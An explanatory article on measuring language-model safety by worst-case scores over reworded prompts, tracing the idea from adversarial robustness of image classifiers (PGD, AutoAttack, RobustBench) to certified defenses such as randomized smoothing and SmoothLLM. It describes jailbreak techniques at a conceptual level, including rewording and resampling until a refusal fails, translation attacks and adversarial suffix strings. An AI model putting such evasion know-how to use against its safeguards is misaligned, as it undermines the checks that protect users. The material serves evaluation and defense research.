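# Worst-Case Safety Scores Near Each Prompt, Compared with Averages over Fixed Prompts

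## What does a worst-case score near each prompt measure?

A worst-case safety score measures how reliably a language model avoids harmful answers when the wording of a request changes. A tester tries each prompt in a test set along with a group of nearby versions, and counts the model as safe on that prompt only if it answers all of them safely. For most published safety scores, the tester instead sends each prompt once, exactly as written, and reports the share of safe answers. The two methods can rank the same models in opposite orders.

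### How a safety benchmark works

A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts, usually requests that a model ought to turn down, such as a request for help in building a phishing website. The tester sends the prompts to the model and passes the answers to a grader, a person or another model that decides whether each answer is unsafe. On a harmful request the safe behavior is normally refusal, and the headline number is the share of prompts that the model refused. In September 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's safety training.)

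Grading can include partial credit. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a benchmark in four languages with results for 14 models, uses GPT-5.4-mini to give one point for a refusal, half a point for a partial or evasive answer and zero for full compliance. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 earned perfect scores only because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so those two scores measure the whole product rather than the model alone.

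The choice of grader strongly affects the score. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases under a keyword check, which treats any answer without a stock refusal phrase as unsafe, but in 2.7% when a language model graded the answers using written instructions. The researchers read one model's 50 answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026), the measured unsafe rates changed more when the grader was changed than when the prompts were.

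A model's answer to the same prompt can also vary by chance. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities it computes from the text so far. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one; at temperature zero it always picks the most likely. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models, 20 times each across four temperatures. The grader's verdict (refusal, partial help or compliance) changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero it changed on 5% to 12% of them, probably because arithmetic on graphics processors does not repeat exactly and because the grader could judge the same answer differently.

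### Three failure measures

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so let s(x) be the probability that a single sampled answer to prompt x is unsafe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A tester can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same prompt and taking the fraction that are unsafe. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts have a small but nonzero s(x), often under 1%, including prompts that the model nearly always refuses.

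Now take N seed prompts x₁, …, x_N, the prompts of the original benchmark. Around each one, define a neighborhood B(xᵢ): the set of variants that count as near xᵢ under some stated rule, with xᵢ itself among them. There are then three ways to summarize failure:

- Failure on the fixed prompts: (1/N) Σᵢ s(xᵢ)
- Average failure in the neighborhood: (1/N) Σᵢ [mean of s(x′) over all x′ in B(xᵢ)]
- Worst failure in the neighborhood: (1/N) Σᵢ [maximum of s(x′) over all x′ in B(xᵢ)]

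If the model always answers a given prompt the same way, s(x) is either 0 or 1, and subtracting each quantity from 1 gives the fixed-prompt score, the neighborhood average and the worst-case score. The worst-case score can never be higher than the other two. Between the fixed-prompt score and the neighborhood average there is no set order, because rewording can make a model safer as easily as less safe. (Other statistics, such as the average over the worst tenth of variants, lie between the average and the maximum.)

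The score takes the worst result near each seed prompt and averages these results over the seeds, so it is not a worst case over everything a user might type. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make the same distinction for image classifiers, which can err when someone alters a picture imperceptibly. They define the true worst case as the largest loss on any possible input, and use the average of the largest losses near a fixed set of points as a practical substitute, which can only understate the true worst case. A language model with a worst-case score of 99% on 100 seed prompts may still fail every time near the remaining seed, and the score does not directly measure how the model handles requests that aren't near any seed.

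The three measures also don't penalize a model for refusing too much, so a model that refuses everything gets 100% on all of them. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) takes its title from this problem. Testers therefore also need a set of harmless prompts to measure over-refusal. In September 2026, Anthropic reported results on both harmful and harmless requests for its Claude Mythos 5.1 model. The model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

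### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose a benchmark has 100 seed prompts and 25 wordings of each, including the original, for a total of 2,500 wordings. Two models are tested on it, and each always gives the same answer when it is given the same wording again. Model A fails on all 25 wordings of four seeds and on nothing else. Model B fails on exactly one wording of every seed, never the original, so both models fail on 100 wordings.

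| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wordings that fail | 4% | 4% |
| Fixed-prompt score | 96% | 100% |
| Neighborhood average | 96% | 96% |
| Worst-case score | 96% | 0% |

Model A scores 96% on both the fixed prompts and the worst case, while model B scores 100% on the fixed prompts and 0% on the worst case. Which model is safer depends on how the user asks. The two are equally risky for a user who picks one of the 25 wordings at random and asks once. But a user who keeps rewording each request until it works will get all 100 harmful answers from B and only four from A.

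Real models fall between A and B. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Heverin (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, starting each with about 65 prompts it had refused, so both scored 100% on the fixed prompts by construction. Heverin then made 25 variants of each prompt. GPT-4o gave partial or full help on 4.4% of the variants and GPT-4.1 on 5.3%, close to the rate in the example. At least one variant got such help for 27.7% of the original prompts with GPT-4o and 31.8% with GPT-4.1.

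Rankings can also reverse in practice. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent 370 harmful requests to five older models at temperature zero. They sent each request in its original wording and in four other versions, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. The table below shows the unsafe rates for three of the models. The middle column is the plain average of the five rates they report for each model.

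| | Original wording | Average of five wordings | Unsafe on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 25.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest unsafe rate of the three models in the first two columns and the highest in the last. Some of these differences are small and could be due to chance. Pro has only one fewer unsafe request than Flash on the original wording, and about ten more than DeepSeek-V3 in the last column. It has 27 more than Flash in the last column, which is harder to explain by chance.

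Researchers had seen the same thing outside safety. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) scored the quality of models' answers to ordinary requests, each worded eleven ways. ChatGPT scored lower than the small model Mistral-7B on the original wording (17.5 to 24.6) but slightly higher on the worst wording (5.4 to 4.2).

### Many tries at the same request

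A patient user need not even change the wording, because the model draws each answer at random. If every try has probability p of producing an unsafe answer and the tries are independent, the chance that all n answers are safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that one try fails, is 1%, then 90 tries produce at least one failure about 60% of the time, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, and 392 tries do so 98% of the time. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. An earlier study had reported 89% success for one jailbreak method and 31% for another, but the first method could succeed on any of 392 sampled answers per request, while the second had only one.

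Repeated sampling also complicates the phrase "safe on every variant". Suppose a model has a 4% chance of answering unsafely on each of 25 wordings of a seed prompt. The average and maximum of s in that neighborhood are both 4%. But a tester who draws one answer per wording, and fails the seed if any answer is unsafe, will fail it 64% of the time if the draws are independent. Readers therefore can't interpret a worst-case score for a model with random answers unless they know how many answers it is based on.

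The formula assumes that p is the same on every try, so it doesn't hold when p is an average over prompts with different failure rates. If 4% of answers are unsafe because four seeds in 100 always fail, as with Model A, 25 tries per seed still expose only those four. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of differences between prompts when they sampled 49 answers to each of 100 harmful prompts from two Llama 2 chat models. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 rose with temperature, because more prompts went from almost no chance of success to a slightly higher chance.

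Failures cluster on particular requests, so variants of one request are not independent tries. In Heverin's data, if variants had failed independently at GPT-4o's rate, about 67% of the seed prompts would have had at least one failure, but he observed 27.7%. Zhou and colleagues likewise calculate that five independent wordings would have produced at least one failure on 26% to 58% of requests, depending on the model, but they found 12% to 28%. A worst-case score therefore has to come from testing the variants of each seed, because it can't be calculated from the average.

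### Finding failures and ruling them out

With 25 wordings and a model that always gives the same answer to the same wording, a tester can try all 25. This is impractical for larger neighborhoods. A 20-word prompt with five acceptable choices for each word has about 95 trillion variants. Testers can try only some of them, so they can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming, the deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, often serves as this kind of existence proof.

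A weak search overstates some models' worst-case scores more than others'. Suppose the tester in the example tries only ten of each seed's 25 wordings, picked at random. Any ten will reveal Model A's four bad seeds. For each seed, the chance of finding Model B's single bad wording is only 10 in 25, so B's worst-case score will come out at around 60% when the true figure is zero. Grading errors aside, a weak search can only overstate the score. Uesato and colleagues make this point about images, where any attack gives only a lower bound on the true risk, and hence an upper bound on the worst-case score.

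Finding no failures is some evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 1% of answers in some category of harm are unsafe, 299 independent prompts have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. The evidence is weaker for rarer failures. With 520 prompts and no failures, the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, but the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3. These calculations also concern the average rate, which one bad variant among trillions barely changes, even though that variant determines the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

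Ruling out failures takes a certificate, which is a proof, sometimes with a stated confidence, that no input in a defined set causes failure. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, contrast certificates with red teaming for the classifiers that screen prompts for language models. Red teaming shows that the attacks someone tried did not work, while a certificate covers every point in a region. A meaningful region is hard to define for text. For images, researchers can use all pictures whose pixels differ from the original by less than some small amount, but text has no obvious equivalent. A guarantee over all possible prompts and answers is even harder to achieve. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which presents a method for steering a model's internal states away from unsafe ones, disclaims any such guarantee because safety data are finite and a state that looks safe can still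 lead to unsafe text.

A failed proof isn't evidence that a neighborhood contains a failure, because the method of proof may be too crude for the model. Proofs therefore give a lower bound on the worst-case score, while searches for failures give an upper bound. If a tester certifies 30 of 100 neighborhoods and finds failures in 45 others, the true score is between 30% and 55%, because the remaining 25 are undecided.

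## How did image classification come to report worst-case accuracy?

Researchers who study image classifiers adopted worst-case scores years before testers of language models did. An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Its ordinary accuracy is the share of test pictures it gets right. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a neural network with high ordinary accuracy could misclassify a picture after a change too small for people to notice. Researchers call these pictures adversarial examples.

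The finding was puzzling because a network that classifies new pictures well should not misclassify one that looks the same as a picture it gets right. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are extremely rare yet lie close to almost every picture, much as the rational numbers take up no length on the number line but lie arbitrarily close to every point on it. If so, a test set would almost never contain an adversarial example, even though nearly every picture in it would have one nearby. Such a network resembles Model B in the earlier example, which scored 100% on the fixed prompts and 0% in the worst case.

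Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to the way networks add up many small effects. A purely linear model multiplies each pixel value by a weight and sums the results. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel for red, green and blue. If an attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that favors the wrong answer, all 3,072 effects add up. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, and with weights of equal size, their combined effect is typically only about 55 times that of a single shift. Random noise can therefore miss a failure that a directed search finds immediately.

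To find the right directions in a real network, an attacker can use the loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct category a low probability. The gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step of size ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

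Here x is the picture, y its correct category, θ the network's weights and L the loss. One network misclassified 89.4% of the handwritten-digit examples made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The researchers also used such examples as training data, which is called adversarial training.

### The min-max objective

Many early defenses dealt with particular attacks, and it was unclear what they guaranteed against others. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started instead from a set S of changes that the attacker may make, and looked for a network that withstands all of them. Their training objective is

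min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Inside the brackets, the attacker chooses the allowed change δ that maximizes the loss on picture x. E averages these maximum losses over all pictures, and training adjusts the weights θ to minimize this average. The objective therefore has the same form as the worst-failure measure for prompts.

For S, the researchers used the L-infinity ball, which contains every picture whose pixel values all lie within ε of the original's. The usual radius for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 color photographs in ten categories, is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so all 3,072 values in a picture can change at once, each by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. Even counting only whole levels, the ball around one picture can hold 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, pictures.

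Nobody can try them all, so Mądry and colleagues searched the ball with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the FGSM step on a smaller scale:

1. Start from a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each pixel value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, set it to the nearest allowed value.
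5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the correction in step 4,

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

During training they ran seven search steps of two levels each on every picture, then updated the weights on the altered pictures. When they trained networks with a weaker search, one-step FGSM with a large ε, the networks learned to handle those FGSM examples but had no resistance to PGD.

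Adversarial accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly at every point in the ball. (Some researchers call it robust accuracy.) It is the image version of the worst-case score, so it can't exceed ordinary accuracy. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gave these results:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original pictures | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 56.1% |
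| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The last three rows are estimates of the same quantity, and the true adversarial accuracy is at most the lowest of them, 45.8%.

To check whether PGD was missing points with much higher loss, the researchers restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though they could not rule out isolated points with far higher loss.

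### Why many reported scores were too high

Poorly chosen attack settings can make a network look safer than it is. On handwritten digits, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues had 93.2% accuracy against a single 40-step run of PGD per picture and 89.3% against 20 runs of 100 steps. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall after a few steps, so a large number of steps is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

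A network's high confidence can also stop the search. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct category. Each term in its gradient is multiplied by either 1 − p or the probability of a wrong category. When p is very close to 1, the gradient is therefore close to zero, and rounding can make it exactly zero. Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any decisions. Croce and Hein tested one network with an ordinary accuracy of 81.30%. Its accuracy was 79.67% against an improved version of PGD that used this loss, but 40.22% against a combination of attacks.

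Some defenses hide the gradient by design. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways this happens. A defense may contain an operation without a useful gradient, such as rounding pixel values. It may alter each picture at random before classifying it, so that the gradient computed for one random draw is unreliable for the next. Or it may pass the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows without limit. In all three cases, misclassified pictures can still be in the ball, and the defense only disables the usual way of finding them. The researchers got around these obstacles by using a smooth approximation of the blocked operation when computing the gradient, by averaging over many random draws, or by rewriting the computation.

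They then tested defenses from papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference. They included those that claimed to resist an attacker with full knowledge of the network, except two with mathematical proofs. They attacked each of the remaining nine under the limits set in its own paper. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The new attacks completely defeated six of these, whose accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% when they were used without additional adversarial training, and partly defeated the seventh, which kept 55% accuracy. The other two defenses used forms of adversarial training. One of these, the network of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy, and the attacks did not contradict its developers' claims.

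Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a search isn't working. One is that an attack without access to the gradient does better than one with access, since extra information should not make an attack weaker. Another is that an attack succeeds less than 100% of the time even with no limit on the size of the change. Such an attack can replace the whole picture, so any remaining accuracy comes from a fault in the search.

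### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that a tester can run without choosing any settings. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their own step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that doesn't change when all the network's output scores are multiplied by a constant. The third looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the output scores. A picture counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. Using different attacks matters because one alone can greatly overstate worst-case accuracy. One network kept 89.48% accuracy against one of the PGD versions and 0% against the other.

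AutoAttack was run on 49 networks that give the same answer each time, all from recent papers on defenses. Adversarial accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but one network, where it was 0.03 percentage points higher. The gap was more than 10 points for 13 networks, including eight where it was more than 30. AutoAttack was also run on nine defenses with random components. Their accuracy was always lower than reported, by more than 10 points for seven of them.

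The drops were uneven enough to change the networks' ranking. A network trained with adversarial interpolation had a reported score of 68.7% on CIFAR-10, ahead of 62.5% for a network trained with additional unlabeled pictures. Under AutoAttack, their scores fell to 36.45% and 59.53%. The first network now also ranked below the older network of Mądry and colleagues, which had dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

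Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that makes scores comparable by using a common threat model, which fixes what the attacker knows and may change. The attacker knows everything about the network, and the radius is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The organizers run AutoAttack themselves. They accept only networks that generally have a nonzero gradient, always give the same answer to the same picture and don't run an optimization procedure while classifying, because they knew of no standard attack they could trust on other networks.

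Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so the leaderboard also records the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Croce and colleagues found an early problem with a defense called k-winners-take-all. Square Attack lowered the defense's accuracy by more than 10 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is one of the warning signs above. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks.

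As of April 2026, the newest entries on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard dated from 2024. A network from Bartoldson and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, ranked first. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that network, ranked second. The table shows these two and some other RobustBench entries, including a network with a layer based on differential equations.

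| Network | Ordinary accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Differential-equation layer | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Standard training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

MeanSparse would rank first if the leaderboard used only AutoAttack, but an attack tailored to its extra operation moved it to second. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best network had an adversarial accuracy of 42.66%.

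Some later results are higher. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with 95.76% ordinary accuracy, though the leaderboard did not list their network in April 2026. The test has hardly changed. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls AutoAttack the evaluation widely considered most reliable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses it at the same radius of 8/255. For the networks in that paper, AutoAttack's two non-PGD attacks found no failures that the PGD versions had missed, as expected if nothing hides the gradient.

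Adversarial accuracy may never reach 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that it levels off below that as computing power and data increase. People also misclassified many of the attacked pictures that the best network got wrong, so the ball may not be the right neighborhood to test.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered pictures. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 95.2% of these pictures correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. They argue that keeping each whole ball on the correct side of the boundary between categories takes a more complicated boundary than separating the pictures themselves. Larger networks did better. Some small networks trained against PGD assigned every picture to the same category.

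*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much ordinary accuracy was lost in 186 robust networks from RobustBench. It compared each network with the best standard network on the same pictures, and with a standard network of the same or a similar design. The gaps below are averages in percentage points.

| Pictures and radius | Ordinary accuracy of robust networks | Gap to best standard network | Gap to similar design |
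|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The last column is the better guide to how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because the best standard networks also differ in design and sometimes in training data. It is partly approximate, since about half of all the matches are to a related design rather than the same one. With exact matches only, the gap is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 show a smaller drop, averaging 5.9 points below the best standard network.

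Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks. Suppose an attacker alters a share q of the pictures and the leaderboard's figures hold for them. The standard network in the earlier table fails on every attacked picture, so it gets 94.78% × (1 − q) of all pictures right. The network of Mądry and colleagues does better only if q is above about 15%. For the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the threshold is about 1.5%. That threshold rises to about 7% if the alternative is the best standard network, which has an ordinary accuracy of 99.5%, and if that network also fails on every attacked picture.

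### What carries over to language models

For any type of model, a worst-case score is only as good as the search behind it. Image researchers' practices of fixing the attacker's limits in advance, combining different kinds of attacks, and letting outsiders tailor attacks to a particular defense also carry over to language models. Some of the researchers moved to language models too. Robey's 2024 dissertation, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, goes from altered images to jailbreaks and includes a public jailbreak benchmark, and his collaborators included the RobustBench paper's four lead authors. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested four leading language models under identical conditions and ranked them by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker.

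Outside testers of commercial language models can often send prompts but can't compute gradients. Image results suggest how much this can matter. Croce and Hein tested the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which scored 53.10% against Square Attack alone, an attack that also works without gradients. The full AutoAttack lowered its score to 44.04%, so a tester without gradients would have overstated the score by nine points. Language models that draw their answers at random would also break RobustBench's rule that a network must always give the same answer to the same input.

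Grading is much easier for images. The tester knows the correct category in advance and assumes it stays the same throughout the ball, so checking an answer means comparing two labels. So a network can't score well by always giving the same answer, as a language model can by refusing everything. A network that calls every picture a cat never changes its answer, but it scores only 10% on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the test pictures are cats.

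Images and text differ most in how distance can be measured. A computer can tell whether a picture lies in the ball by subtracting one list of numbers from another. Counting changed words in a text is just as easy, but it is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since inserting "not" reverses a sentence and a good translation keeps the meaning even though every word is different. A search also can't move gradually from one word to another as it does between levels of brightness. Testers of language models therefore have to decide which prompts count as near a seed prompt, and if two teams decide differently, readers can't compare their scores the way they can compare two entries on RobustBench.

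## When can the worst case be proved?

For image classifiers, researchers can prove that a network gives the same answer for every picture within a set distance of a test picture, rather than only search for failures. Proofs for language models cover much less, and some depend on assumptions that experiments contradict.

One method of proof, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the range it can take in the ball and carries these ranges through the network. If a unit in the first layer computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1, and this range goes into the next layer. If the lowest possible final score of the correct category is above the highest possible score of every other category, the network classifies the whole ball correctly. This proof applies to the network itself and holds with certainty.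 But the ranges are often too wide, because the method treats values as if they varied independently. For instance, it puts a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always zero. The excess tends to grow from layer to layer, so in a large network the final ranges usually overlap and the method can't prove that the classification is correct.

### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a proof that works for any network, whatever its layers do. They add random noise to a picture many times, let the network classify each noisy copy, and return the most common category. The result is a new, smoothed classifier g:

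g(x) = the category c with the largest P[ f(x + δ) = c ], where δ ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here f is the original network, and δ is Gaussian noise that changes each pixel value independently, with standard deviation σ.

If an attacker alters the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too. Most copies of the altered picture could just as well have come from the original, so the votes can't change much. Cohen and colleagues proved exactly how much they can change. They measure distance in the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. If the top category has probability p at the original picture, then at any picture a distance r away its probability is at least

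Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The top category keeps more than half of the votes as long as r is smaller than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the two-class form, which treats all the other categories as one. When there are more than two categories, a separate bound on the runner-up can give a larger radius, as *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains.

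If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. If an attacker moves the picture by 0.5, the top category still has at least 91% of the votes. At a distance of 1.0 it has at least 63%, and at 1.16 the guaranteed share falls to 50% and the guarantee ends.

Nobody can compute p exactly, so the tester classifies many noisy copies and calculates a lower bound. If all n copies get the same category, the 99.9% confidence lower bound is 0.001^(1/n), because a smaller p would produce n matching results less than 0.1% of the time. This is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard way to bound a probability from a count. With σ = 0.5, the radius is at most 1.23 with 1,000 copies and 1.91 with 100,000.

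An L2 radius is hard to compare with the L-infinity radius on RobustBench. In the CIFAR-10 ball, an attacker can change all 3,072 values by 8 levels, an L2 distance of 1.74 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. A certified radius of 1.16 covers a change of only about 5 levels in every value. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% within a radius of 0.5. That radius allows a change of 127 levels in a single value, but only a third of a level in each value if all 150,528 values in a picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels change equally.

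More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes pictures harder to recognize, which lowers p. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several studies that found this trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The network inside it, run once without noise, may still misclassify a picture within the radius.

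### Certificates for edited text

A word can't be shifted slightly the way a pixel value can, so certificates for text need a different kind of neighborhood and a different kind of noise. The neighborhood can be defined by a list of permitted synonyms for each word, as in the earlier example of a 20-word prompt with 95 trillion variants. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so a tester can start interval bound propagation from ranges wide enough to include a word and all its synonyms. A smoothed classifier can instead swap words for synonyms at random and take a vote. Interval bounds give a certain guarantee about the original classifier, while smoothing gives a guarantee about the voting system with a stated confidence. Both methods can cover every combination of the listed synonyms at once. However, *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that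 smoothing certificates for word substitution do not cover inserted or deleted words.

Their own method covers insertions, deletions and substitutions. It measures edit distance, the smallest number of these edits that turns one text into another. The smoothed classifier deletes words at random from many copies of a text, classifies what is left of each and takes a vote.

Suppose it deletes each word with probability 90% and an attacker replaces one word. In 90% of the copies the replaced word is gone, and the remaining words are the same as if nobody had touched the text. The attacker can therefore affect at most 10% of the votes. After r substitutions, all the replaced words are gone in a share 0.9ʳ of the copies, so the top category's probability is at least

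p − (1 − 0.9ʳ)

With p = 0.99, this is 52% for six substitutions and 47% for seven. With two categories, the certified radius is therefore six. Insertions and deletions do no more damage than substitutions here, so the certificate covers any mix of six edits.

Longer texts stay recognizable with a larger share of their words missing, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. A variant, AdaptDel+, tunes the rate separately for different ranges of length. Huang and colleagues tested both with RoBERTa, a small language model they trained to classify the sentiment of restaurant and film reviews and to detect spam and unreliable news. They used 4,000 copies per text and 95% confidence. Compared with earlier methods that delete or mask a fixed share of words, the average certified radius was more than 50% larger, and ordinary accuracy was at most 2% lower.

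Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of texts in the certified region grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That corresponds to only about four or five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 words, each further substitution in a 230-word text multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly one to ten million. Most of those texts are also nonsense, and they acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for similarity of meaning.

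A system like this could screen prompts before they reach a chatbot. The certificate would then cover the screen's decision, but not the chatbot's answers.

### SmoothLLM

Robey and three colleagues brought smoothing to chatbots in 2023 with SmoothLLM. It defends against jailbreaks that add a string of seemingly random characters to a harmful request. An automated search tunes the string token by token, and a few typing errors often make it useless. SmoothLLM introduces such errors deliberately:

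1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each at random.
2. Send every copy to the model, and let a grader decide whether each answer is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers from the winning side.

The certificate assumes that the attack string is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails whenever at least k of its characters change. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy fails to jailbreak the model. Under the assumption, α is at least the probability that k or more of the random changes land in the attack string. The defense works if at least half of the N copies fail to jailbreak the model, which happens with probability

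Σ from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N of C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 10 and α = 0.8, the result is about 0.994. (A tie counts as a successful defense. If it didn't, the figure would be 0.967.) Voting thus turns an 80% chance of stopping the attack into one above 99%.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really do fail after k changes. They attacked two older open-weight models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and altered more and more characters of the attack strings. Success became rarer but did not drop to zero at any threshold. For scattered random changes on Llama 2, they fitted the curve

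success rate ≈ 0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The last term doesn't depend on k, so on this curve at least 1.3% of altered attacks succeed however many characters change. When the changed characters were consecutive, the minimum was 4.3%.

They therefore weaken the assumption. An attack string is "(k, ε)-unstable" if it succeeds with probability at most ε once k or more characters have changed. The weaker assumption multiplies the earlier lower bound on α by 1 − ε. For example, if a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and each copy gets 24 random changes, at least eight changes land in the attack string 86% of the time. If k is 8 and ε is 5%, α is at least 0.95 × 0.86, or about 0.82, and using ten copies stops the attack 99.6% of the time.

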